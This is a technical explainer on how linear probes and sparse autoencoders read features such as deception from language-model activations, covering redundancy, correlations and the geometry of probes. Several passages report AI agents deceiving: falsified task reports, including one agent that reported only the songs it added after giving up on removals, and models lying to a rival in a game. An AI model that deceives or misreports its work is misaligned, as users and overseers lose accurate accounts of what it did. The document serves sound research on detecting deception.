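# Redundant features in language models and what linear probes can tell about a model's intent

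## Features, linear probes and three meanings of redundancy

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property of a neural network's processing from the numbers inside the network. Researchers attach probes to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to find out, for example, whether a model represents a sentence as true or whether an assistant is deceiving its user. Detecting deception matters for AI safety because a model that deceives well may show no sign of it in its text. But it raises a statistical problem that neuroscientists have debated since the 1990s, when they began to record from many brain cells at once. The signals a probe adds up tend to rise and fall together, so a hundred of them may carry far less information than a hundred independent signals, or occasionally more.

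Suppose an assistant answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when told to mislead a rival quiz team. A probe for knowingly false answers should fire on "Sydney" and not on "Canberra". It also shouldn't fire when the assistant names the wrong capital because it has the fact wrong.

### Activations and features

As Laubrock (2026) describes in *Represented but misread*, a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an internal state for every token in each of its several dozen layers. This state, called an activation and written h, is a vector of often thousands of numbers. The activation at one token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones, so the activation at the end of "Sydney" can carry information about the instruction, the question and the answer.

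A feature is a direction in the space of activations whose strength tracks some property of the text or of the model's processing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote an activation as a sum of such directions:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly it is active. They found "feature" hard to define. They considered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early.

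Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network kept more than two and let their directions overlap, which they call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like a faint activation of the features it overlaps with. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bound the number of dimensions needed. If at most k of m features are active at once, roughly k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature with a linear probe, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

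Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are less than 90 degrees apart, so a probe along the stored "cat" direction would also respond to "happy". A probe at right angles to "happy" avoids this and still reads "cat" perfectly.

Researchers have to find a model's features, and one way to get candidates is to train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. It needs no labels, whereas a probe starts with a label that somebody cares about and looks for one direction that predicts it.

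### How a probe is trained, scored and given a threshold

The probe computes a score, w·h + b, where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To fit w and b, a researcher collects answers labelled "knowingly false" or "not", runs each through the model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then uses a standard method such as logistic regression to find values that push the two groups' scores apart, and tests the probe on answers not used in the fitting.

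Most of the difficulty in training a probe lies in choosing the examples. A common method presents simple statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. They interpret this as evidence that instruction pairs capture deceptive intent rather than the content of particular statements. One would also expect this result if a probe picked up whatever happened to differ between the two prompts.

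The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value far below 0.5 means the probe still distinguishes the two classes but ranks them backwards. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model should tell a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. For one model that lied to the rival every time, a probe fitted only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on the rival ones. Reversing the probe's sign gives 0.994. In the ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the game called for were always the same, so the training data could not show which of the two the probe was reading.

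AUROC leaves open where to put the threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two matters. Its measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

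The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A probe that catches 84% of false answers while flagging 16% of the others has a d′ of about 2. At a higher threshold, the same probe might catch 50% of false answers and flag only 2.3% of the others, and its d′ would still be about 2. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

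Real scores may not fit the normal-curve assumption. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under various pressures and checked the agents' reports against the execution record. Their deception probe scores every token an agent wrote and takes the highest score as the score for the whole run. On 37 runs with a falsified report and 295 without, it reached an AUROC of 0.979. Under the normal-curve assumption, that is a d′ of about 2.9, and a threshold with 1% false alarms should catch about 71% of the falsified runs. The probe caught 18.9% at 1% false alarms, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. The comparison is rough, with only 37 positives, and it probably makes the probe look better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per turn and a run has many turns. Anyone who plans to monitor millions of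 conversations should check the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate as well as the AUROC.

### Three things that go by the name of redundancy

People call two features redundant when their directions are nearly parallel, when they fire on the same inputs, or when they carry the same information about a label. Any of these can be true without the others.

Parallel directions are a geometric property, and they don't determine whether two features are active on the same inputs. Superposition works best when overlapping features are seldom active together, so two features can have similar directions and almost never be active on the same input. Features at right angles can also be active on exactly the same texts.

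Whether two features fire together depends on the set of texts, and this too gives little information about the label. Suppose a researcher has 100 true answers and 100 knowingly false ones. Feature G tracks geography, feature C tracks city names, and each is either on or off.

| G | C | Knowingly false | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 50 | 40 |
| on | off | 0 | 10 |
| off | on | 10 | 0 |
| off | off | 40 | 50 |

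The two features agree on 180 of the 200 answers, a correlation of 0.8, but they share no information about falsehood. C is on for 60 false answers and 40 true ones, while G is on for exactly half of each group, so G on its own gives no information about the label. Adding G to a probe still raises its AUROC, from 0.60 when it scores answers by C alone to 0.64 when it scores them by 2C − G, because G helps cancel the part of C that comes from the topic.

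The opposite case is also easy to build. If one feature fires on every knowingly false answer and another fires on every true one, the two never fire together, but either one alone determines the label.

Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, puts numbers on the third sense. It starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use it to find repetitive steps in a model's reasoning, but the identity holds for any two sources X and Y and any label L:

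I(L; X, Y) = redundant + unique to X + unique to Y + synergistic

Information about a label L is redundant if either source supplies it alone, unique if only one source does, and synergistic if it appears only when both sources are used together. The information X alone gives about L, I(L; X), is the sum of the redundant part and the part unique to X. None of the parts can be negative, and defining one of them determines the rest. Halder and colleagues define the part unique to X as the least information about L that X could add to Y, over all joint distributions that preserve each source's own relation to the label.

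They illustrate the parts with a target of three random bits. X contains the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit scrambled by a coin flip. Y contains the second bit and the result of the coin flip. The first bit is unique to X, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic because recovering it requires both the scrambled bit and the coin flip.

In the table, G alone gives zero bits about the label, so the redundant part must also be zero. C alone gives 0.029 bits, all of it unique. The pair gives 0.108 bits, which leaves 0.079 bits of synergy. Most of the information these two strongly correlated features give about the label is therefore available only from both together.

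### Signal correlation, noise correlation and what a language model changes

Neuroscientists split correlation another way, into signal correlation and noise correlation. *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, 2006) starts with the fact that neurons are noisy, so the pattern of activity differs when an animal sees the same picture twice. A neuron's response on one trial is its average response to that picture plus a fluctuation. Signal correlation is the correlation between two neurons' average responses across different pictures, and it is positive if both respond more to vertical stripes than to horizontal ones. Noise correlation is the correlation between their fluctuations "at fixed stimulus attributes" (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015, *Neural population coding*).

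*Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* describes a simple calculation for 72 moving stripe patterns. It subtracts each neuron's average response to a pattern from its individual responses to that pattern, then correlates the remainders between pairs of neurons.

A language model has no trials in this sense. Its activation is a function of the text, so running the same text through the same layer again gives the same activation, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Sampling the next word is random, but it changes the text. To use the neuroscientists' terms, we have to treat the label as the stimulus and the many texts that share a label as repeated trials. Noise correlation then means that two features vary together among texts with the same label. In the table, G and C have a noise correlation of 0.82 among the false answers and also among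 the true ones. Signal correlation means that two features both shift when the label changes. With only two labels, it is either positive, if they shift in the same direction, or negative, if they shift in opposite directions. G and C have no signal correlation because G does not shift.

The same calculation works for a language model, but the result means something different. For the Sydney probe, the noise is topic, length, tone, language and everything else that differs between false answers. These features have content of their own, and a researcher can look them up, label them and control for them. The noise correlations also depend on which answers are in the dataset, so adding a thousand answers about cooking changes them even though the model's weights stay the same. Some of the variation in brains can be explained too, since Panzeri and colleagues attribute a significant share of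 trial-to-trial variation to the brain's state, such as changes in arousal. Still, an experimenter who repeats a stimulus is measuring a property of the animal, whereas a language model's noise correlations are a property of the model and the dataset together.

### What intent means and why its labels are indirect

Intent means what a model is trying to bring about in a given response, such as deceiving a user or pleasing whoever grades the answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. A knowingly false answer only requires the model to state the opposite of what it believes, which an actor on stage does without deceiving anybody. A model can also deceive without making a false statement. In Zhang and colleagues'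 tests, one agent asked to add songs to a playlist and remove others made the additions, gave up on the removals, and reported only the additions.

Researchers cannot measure intent directly, so they infer it from the scenario and the behaviour. For the Sydney answer, they would observe that the model says Canberra when asked plainly, then infer that it still believes Canberra under the new instruction and that it said Sydney in order to mislead.

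Smith and colleagues show how the other two can fail. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to argue it out of the idea, and they concluded that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, it would be wrong to label the model as lying about its identity. Role-play complicates the last step. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was cast as a guard who must hide a security breach from the president, it wrote a short scene that described the guard's rigid posture and steady gaze. The answer would count as dishonest under the benchmark's rules, but the model may have been writing fiction on request.

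Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this by labelling reports instead of aims. Their automated judge assesses whether a report materially misleads the user given what the agent had already observed, regardless of the agent's subjective intent. This makes the labels more reliable but the claim narrower. The 37 falsified reports came from Gemini models, whose activations outsiders cannot see, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. The AUROC of 0.979 therefore measures how well a probe on one model's activations detects misleading reports written by another, which is a further step away from measuring intent.

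## Why features in a language model fire together

Two features may fire together because of the texts a researcher chose, the way the model stores the features, or the tool used to find them. Choosing different texts removes a correlation that comes from the texts, but not an overlap in the model's weights. A correlation created by the tool isn't in the model.

### Concepts that keep company in text

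Text that mentions Sydney is more likely than other text to mention harbours, Melbourne and flights, so the features for all of these tend to be active on the same inputs. The link is stricter when one concept is an example of another. Sydney is a city, so a feature for Sydney should be active only where a feature for cities is active too. Researchers call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child.

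*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied which words appear together in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The study took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding prepositions and similar words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. January appeared with February or December more often than with August. Ten thousand words form about 50 million pairs, but far fewer patterns, such as season or sport, can account for most of the variation. This means that the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of words varies together, is nearly low-rank. The patterns are its principal components.

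A researcher's dataset also makes some features fire together, and one such pairing reversed the scores in Jayabahu's game. If every knowingly false answer in the dataset follows an instruction to mislead a rival, a feature for rivalry will fire together with a feature for falsehood.

### Related features stored in similar directions

Elhage and colleagues treated the overlap between stored features as a cost, but Prieto and colleagues found that it can also help. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to squeeze the list of words in a block into far fewer than 10,000 dimensions. If x₁ is 1 when the first word is present and 0 when it is absent, and W₁ is that word's direction, the rebuilt value is

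x̂₁ = ReLU( |W₁|² x₁ + (W₁·W₂) x₂ + (W₁·W₃) x₃ + … + b₁ )

The term with x₁ is the signal, the word's own contribution. The terms with x₂, x₃ and so on are interference from other words whose directions overlap with W₁. The ReLU replaces a negative result with zero, and b₁ is a constant. When words are rare and unrelated, the interference is noise. |W₁|² must then be close to 1 to preserve the signal, and b₁ must be negative so that the ReLU removes faint false activations.

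Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. It can give each word a weight of 1/√2 and set the constants to zero. When the words appear, each word's own signal contributes ½ to its rebuilt value and interference from the other word contributes the other ½, so the network rebuilds both perfectly.

The same thing happens with many features. Without the ReLU, the best network with m dimensions keeps the m largest principal components of the data. If those components hold all the variation, the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − |Wᵢ|²)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the feature's value measured from its average. This is the part of the value that the signal leaves out. Real text is only nearly low-rank, so some variation falls outside the m components, and the interference partly restores the missing value and partly adds noise.

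In the two-word example, this causes errors when only one of the words appears. The network rebuilds both at ½, which is too weak for the word that is present and a false positive for the other. A negative constant can suppress the false positive, but it weakens the true word further. Worse, the stored number is the same whichever word appeared, so no probe could distinguish them.

Prieto and colleagues saw milder versions of this in their trained networks. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was only 0.2, against a target of 1, and words such as "December" were needed to bring it closer to the target. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames when each appeared alone, yet it captured more than half of their variance in ordinary text. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out blocks containing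 "Beatles".

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours this kind of sharing. Storing d features separately at full strength in m dimensions requires a sum of about d, while the principal-component solution requires only m. That is 1 instead of 2 for the two words above, and 1,000 instead of 10,000 for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions. A tight limit on dimensions also favours sharing. With 200 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

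Each month of the year co-occurs most with its neighbours in the calendar, so the two largest principal components of the month data place the twelve months in a ring. The directions that the network learned for the months form the same ring. Other researchers had already found such a ring in real language models. No month's direction was at right angles to all the others, but a linear decoder still recovered the months almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98.

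In a network with 800 dimensions, only the 522 most frequent words passed a test of linear readability, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder. Words that the network rebuilt poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still sat in sensible clusters because the network had placed them along directions they share with related words. If a language model stored "this answer is a lie" this weakly, a probe for lying could still score well by detecting secrecy or rivalry, and the probe's direction would look reasonable next to those of related concepts.

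The evidence comes mainly from small autoencoders. Prieto and colleagues also found the clusters and the ring in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, but they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far. No one has yet shown how much of a large model's geometry arises this way.

Features can also form an orderly arrangement without occurring together. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to work out the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network needed coordinates for its task, so cities with similar coordinates ended up close together. To distinguish this case from the ring of months,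 one has to check which features are active on the same inputs.

### How a sparse autoencoder distorts correlations

Researchers usually make that check with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The encoder determines which latents fire on an activation and how strongly. The decoder holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in most designs, few active latents. Either goal can distort the correlations that researchers see.

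Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed what the first goal does when there are fewer latents than features. They built artificial activations from two features at right angles. One feature, the parent, was active on 25% of inputs. The other, the child, was active on a fifth of those inputs (5% of the total) and no others. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent. The latent contained about one part child to four parts parent, though ideally it would track only the parent.

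A latent that reads and writes along one direction of length 1, with no constant term, rebuilds parent-only inputs perfectly if it points exactly along the parent. But it misses the child entirely on the 5% of inputs with both features, which gives an average squared error of 0.050. Tilting the latent towards the child adds a small error on the parent-only inputs and removes a larger one on the inputs with both features. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the direction has 0.24 parts child to one part parent. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. A stronger penalty on active latents doesn't help, because the child never appears without the parent, so the tilted latent fires no more often than the untilted one.

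Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the child feature could also fire alone but fired more often with the parent, hedging occurred under a weak penalty and disappeared under a strong one. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. When the features were independent, the latent picked up none of the second.

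To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. The addition should shift an old latent's decoder direction along a new latent's direction only if the old latent had contained part of the feature that the new one now represents. They subtracted the shift expected along random directions. They tested autoencoders with between 128 and 65,536 latents on Google's Gemma-2-2B. All of them showed hedging, but it was far worse at 4,096 latents and below.

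Making the autoencoder wider causes a different problem, called absorption. A latent for US cities may fire on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents. For Detroit, the autoencoder fires only the "Detroit" latent, which also adds the "US city" direction, so it needs one fewer active latent.

Absorption can reverse the sign of a correlation. In Chanin and colleagues' example, the parent and child features have a correlation of 0.40. Suppose a wider autoencoder has a latent for each, and the child's latent always fires instead of the parent's when the child is present. The parent's latent then fires on 20% of inputs and the child's on 5%, but they never fire together, so their correlation is −0.11. A researcher who looked only at the latents would conclude that the two features are slightly less likely to occur together than chance, even though the parent is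 present whenever the child is.

### Near-duplicate latents

An autoencoder can also assign several latents to one direction. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for such duplicates in more than 600 autoencoders. They counted two latents as redundant when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions exceeded 0.7, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. They also ranked latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on each input, averaged over inputs.

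In the median autoencoder, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. The dominant latents were also slightly harder to interpret. Zhang and Wang had a language model describe each latent from examples, then had a judge model use the description to rank three new examples by how strongly the latent fired on them. The judge ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The difference was not significant in two of the seven designs they tested. The excess of duplicates is larger than this difference, and it affects the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction.

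Some near-duplicate latents hardly ever fire together. In an autoencoder trained on the small model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions, which determine when each latent fires, had a similarity of only 0.21. The first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active, the two changed the model's next-word predictions in nearly the same way.

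In feature sharding, an autoencoder splits roughly one direction into two latents that fire in different contexts. A researcher who studied the firing patterns would see two unrelated features. The same could happen to a feature for deception, with one latent for lies in role-play and another for lies about completed work. Neither would look like a general deception feature on its own. About a fifth of the pairs with similar decoder directions were sharded, firing at largely separate positions.

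Concepts with a continuous range of values, such as temperature, age and colour, split in yet another way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models represent these concepts along curved surfaces, which an autoencoder can cover in several ways. A few latents may fire together on every value and jointly give the position. Alternatively, each latent may cover its own stretch, one for cold and one for hot, so that they rarely fire together. The autoencoders in the paper mixed the two, with many redundant latents for some stretches of the range. Comparing the latents' directions was not enough to regroup them, but Bhalla and colleagues could do so by looking for pairs that fired together more or less often than expected.

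### Separate latents, entangled effects

The distortions above are easiest to prove with artificial features, because a researcher then knows the right answer. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with real language models, using sentences generated from a grammar that controls four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the sentences used to fit the autoencoders and probes. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed the same, so any change in the results had to come from the autoencoders and probes.

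Supervised probes tracked the concepts best. Their readings stayed fairly stable until the correlation in the training sentences reached 0.5 and worsened beyond that, as did those of most autoencoders. This limit is a practical one, since in principle even a couple of examples in which one concept appears without the other are enough to distinguish them. One type of autoencoder, designed to learn from the differences between paired sentences, did not worsen until the correlation was perfect.

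Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Predictions of a concept kept improving as the researchers added latents, up to at least ten. These latents looked well separated by the usual measures, which should mean that turning one up changes only its own concept.

Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering the model. They set the best latent for a concept to five times its highest normal value, let the model continue from there, and used probes at the last layer to see which concepts changed. The intended concept changed, but so did many others. Their selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on the other concepts. It averaged about 0.3 in most conditions, and at that score the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. Raising the correlation in the training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9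 made little difference, so hedging on correlated sentences is unlikely to be the main cause.

Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls such latents disjoint, because neither alters what the other does. Disjoint latents can still affect the same concept, just as a heater and an open window both affect the temperature of a room. So latents that look separate may still be dependent in their effect on the model's output. However, the test was narrow, covering only four concepts and sentences from a simple grammar, and the steering was strong, at five times the normal maximum.

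### One job per neuron and several neurons per job

Some researchers now argue that studying the model's own neurons can avoid these problems. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer that computes one number and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the activation. Many researchers had given up on neurons because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% more have two related functions. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A companion study of a different Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal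 et al., 2026), also found that most neurons have one function or one that clearly dominates, although some have several unrelated ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, examined what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

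If this is right, neurons mix unrelated concepts much less than the standard account of superposition suggests. But they could still be redundant, since a hundred neurons could all represent the same single concept. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives a direct example of shared function in six neurons that handle the pairing of "an" with a vowel. The researchers switched off almost all the other neurons in the same layers and tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six. They used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-word predictions moved from the original ones, where 0 means no change. The divergence was 4.56 with all six neurons off,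 0.68 with only the strongest on, and 0.06 with all six on. The strongest neuron alone therefore recovers most of the behaviour, and various combinations of the others can partly make up for its absence. The paper calls this "redundant voting".

Researchers still disagree about how many neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they ranked, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. These counts don't show how many neurons have the same function, but they are large enough that many could.

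A probe can detect this sharing only indirectly, because the activation it reads is a running sum of what earlier neurons have added. Six neurons look like one strong feature if they all add the same direction, and like several correlated features if they add different directions.

### Telling the model's correlations from the tool's

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for secrecy and one for false statements, and the two fire together on a set of lies. The easiest check is for a researcher to label the texts for both concepts, without using the autoencoder, and count how often the labels coincide. If the latents' correlation is much stronger than the labels', the overlap of the concepts in the texts doesn't fully explain it.

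The researcher can then build a balanced set, with equal numbers of texts for each of the four combinations: secret and false, secret and true, open and false, open and true. This removes the correlation between the labels. If the latents still fire together, the cause is in the model or the autoencoder. To find out which, the researcher can fit a linear probe for each concept to the raw activations on the balanced texts and check whether the secrecy probe's score changes with falsehood. In a similar check by Mueller and colleagues, each probe was at chance on the other concepts. If the probes separate secrecy from falsehood and the latents don't, the autoencoder has probably mixed them. The researcher can test that explanation directly by adding latents and checking whether the old ones change, as Chanin and colleagues did. If no probe can separate the two concepts either, the overlap is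 more likely to be in the model.

Latents that never fire together also need checking, because absorption and sharding can both keep related latents from firing together. Similar decoder directions suggest that two latents may be related. The next step is Zhang and Wang's test, which adds each direction to the same prompts and compares the effects on the output.

A balanced set is hard to build for intent. Texts about secrets that contain no lies are easy to write, but it is much harder to get a model to lie without an instruction, a role or a motive in the prompt, and each of these activates features of its own.

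## How correlation between two features changes what a probe can read

Two features may still rise and fall together among answers with the same label after a researcher has ruled out the autoencoder as the cause. A probe that uses both may then read the label better or worse than it would from two independent features, depending on how far each feature shifts when the label changes. With only two features, one can work out the effect by hand.

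### The best linear probe for two overlapping clouds

Each activation is a point in space, so the knowingly false answers form one cloud of points and the other answers form a second. Let Δμ be the mean difference, the first cloud's average activation minus the second's, and let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together inside a cloud. We assume for now that both clouds are Gaussian, with a bell curve in every direction, and have the same Σ.

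If a probe has weights w, the average scores of the two clouds differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a cloud have a variance of wᵀΣw. The probe's sensitivity is therefore

d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

To find the best weights, stretch and squeeze the space until both clouds are round. Every direction then has a standard deviation of 1, so the best direction runs straight from one centre to the other, and d′ is the distance between the centres. Undoing the stretch gives

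w = Σ⁻¹Δμ  and  d′² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. Multiplying by it gives less weight to directions in which the clouds are wide and more to directions in which they are narrow. No other classifier, linear or not, does better on two Gaussian clouds of the same shape.

If both classes have the same number of examples, the best threshold is halfway between their average scores, d′/2 standard deviations from each. The accuracy is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

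Neuroscientists call the same expression linear Fisher information. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) gives it as f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, where f′ is the change in each neuron's average response per unit change in the stimulus, such as one degree of tilt. It measures how well a linear decoder can distinguish two nearly identical stimuli. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) extends it to stimuli that are far apart, where it equals d′² divided by the squared distance between the stimuli. That paper's accuracy formula is Φ(d′/√2) because the task is to compare two presentations with each other, rather than one presentation with a threshold. The AUROC also compares two examples, so for Gaussian clouds it has the same formula.

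Putting measured averages and covariances into the formula for d′² gives a result that is too high, partly because the formula squares the measurement error in Δμ, which raises the total on average. Testing a fitted decoder on new data gives a result that is too low, because a decoder fitted to limited data is never quite the best one. In a simulation with 50 neurons, Kanitscheider and colleagues needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons before this second estimate reached 90% of the true information. They derived a correction for the first bias, but it requires an invertible covariance matrix. For an activation of 4,000 numbers, that would take more than 2,000 labelled answers per class, which is more than many deception datasets contain.

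### Three pairs of features

If two features each have a variance of 1 within a cloud and are independent, a curve around most of the cloud is a circle. If their correlation ρ is 0.5, the curve is an ellipse whose long axis lies along the diagonal on which both features rise together. The variance is 1 + ρ = 1.5 along the long axis and 1 − ρ = 0.5 along the short axis. The line between the two clouds' centres has a component along each axis, and d′² is the sum of the squared components, each divided by the variance along its axis.

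Suppose one feature tracks falsehood, the other tracks secrecy, and both are higher by 1 in knowingly false answers. The two ellipses then lie end to end, with their tips overlapping. Their centres are separated along the long axis by a squared distance of 2, so d′² = 2/(1 + ρ) = 1.33, compared with 2 for independent features. The correlation lowers d′² because when one feature is high by chance, the other probably is too, so adding them averages away less of the noise.

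Now suppose one feature counts false statements and the other counts true ones. Long answers contain more of both, so the features rise together. When an answer is knowingly false, the first feature goes up by 1 and the second goes down by 1. This separates the ellipses entirely along their short axis, by a squared distance of 2, so d′² = 2/(1 − ρ) = 4. The best probe subtracts the second feature from the first, which cancels much of the effect of length.

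In the third pair, one feature goes up by 1 and the other doesn't change with the label. The ellipses are offset horizontally, so half of the squared distance between their centers lies along each of their axes. The sum is 0.5/1.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.33, or 1/(1 − ρ²), compared with 1 for the first feature alone. The second feature can't distinguish the classes by itself, but it shares some of the first one's noise. Subtracting half of the second feature from the first therefore keeps the shift of 1 and lowers the variance from 1 to 0.75.

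| Effect of the label | Best weights | d′², independent | d′², ρ = 0.5 | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up by 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| One up by 1, one down by 1 | 1 and −1 | 2 | 4 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| One up by 1, one unchanged | 1 and −0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 69.1% | 71.8% |

The city-name and geography features in the earlier table of 200 answers are a pair of the third type. City names alone give a d′² of 0.17, and adding geography raises it to 0.50. If the features were Gaussian, the AUROC would rise from 0.61 to 0.69. The actual rise, from 0.60 to 0.64, is smaller because two on/off features can produce only four different activations, which leaves many answers tied.

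When only one feature shifts, the best probe points about 27 degrees away from the mean difference. A probe that ignored the covariance and followed the mean difference would have a d′² of only 1. In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) stress that the noise that matters is the noise along the most informative direction, which usually differs from the direction of the mean difference.

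### The sign rule and its limits

A positive noise correlation hurt the pair that shifts together and helped the pair that shifts in opposite directions. *The sign rule and beyond* (Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown, 2013) proves a version of this for any number of neurons. If the signal and noise correlations have opposite signs for every pair, the population carries more linear Fisher information than independent neurons would. If they have the same sign for every pair, it carries less, but this second result holds only when the noise correlations are very weak.

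The proof starts from independent features and adds a small covariance cᵢⱼ to each pair. To a first approximation, d′² changes by

−2 × the sum over all pairs of cᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ / (σᵢ²σⱼ²)

where δᵢ is the shift of feature i and σᵢ² is its variance. A pair contributes a gain when cᵢⱼ has the opposite sign to δᵢδⱼ. To deal with larger correlations, Hu and colleagues show that the information is a convex function of the correlations. If one keeps strengthening them in fixed proportions, the slope of the information never decreases. A curve that starts upwards therefore keeps rising, but a curve that starts downwards can turn and end up higher than it began. This is why the promise of a gain holds at any strength while the warning of a loss doesn't.

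The rule doesn't cover a pair in which only one feature shifts, because δᵢδⱼ is then zero. For such a pair, the curve is flat at zero correlation and rises on both sides, so correlation of either sign helps the probe.

The sign rule compares correlated features with independent ones, but it doesn't identify the best correlations, which must also be consistent with one another. Suppose three features all shift by 1. Under the rule, every pair should be negatively correlated, but if the first and third both tend to be high when the second is low, they will tend to be high together. If all three correlations equal ρ, then ρ can't go below −0.5. As ρ approaches −0.5, the noise in the sum of the three features approaches zero and d′² = 3/(1 + 2ρ) grows without bound.

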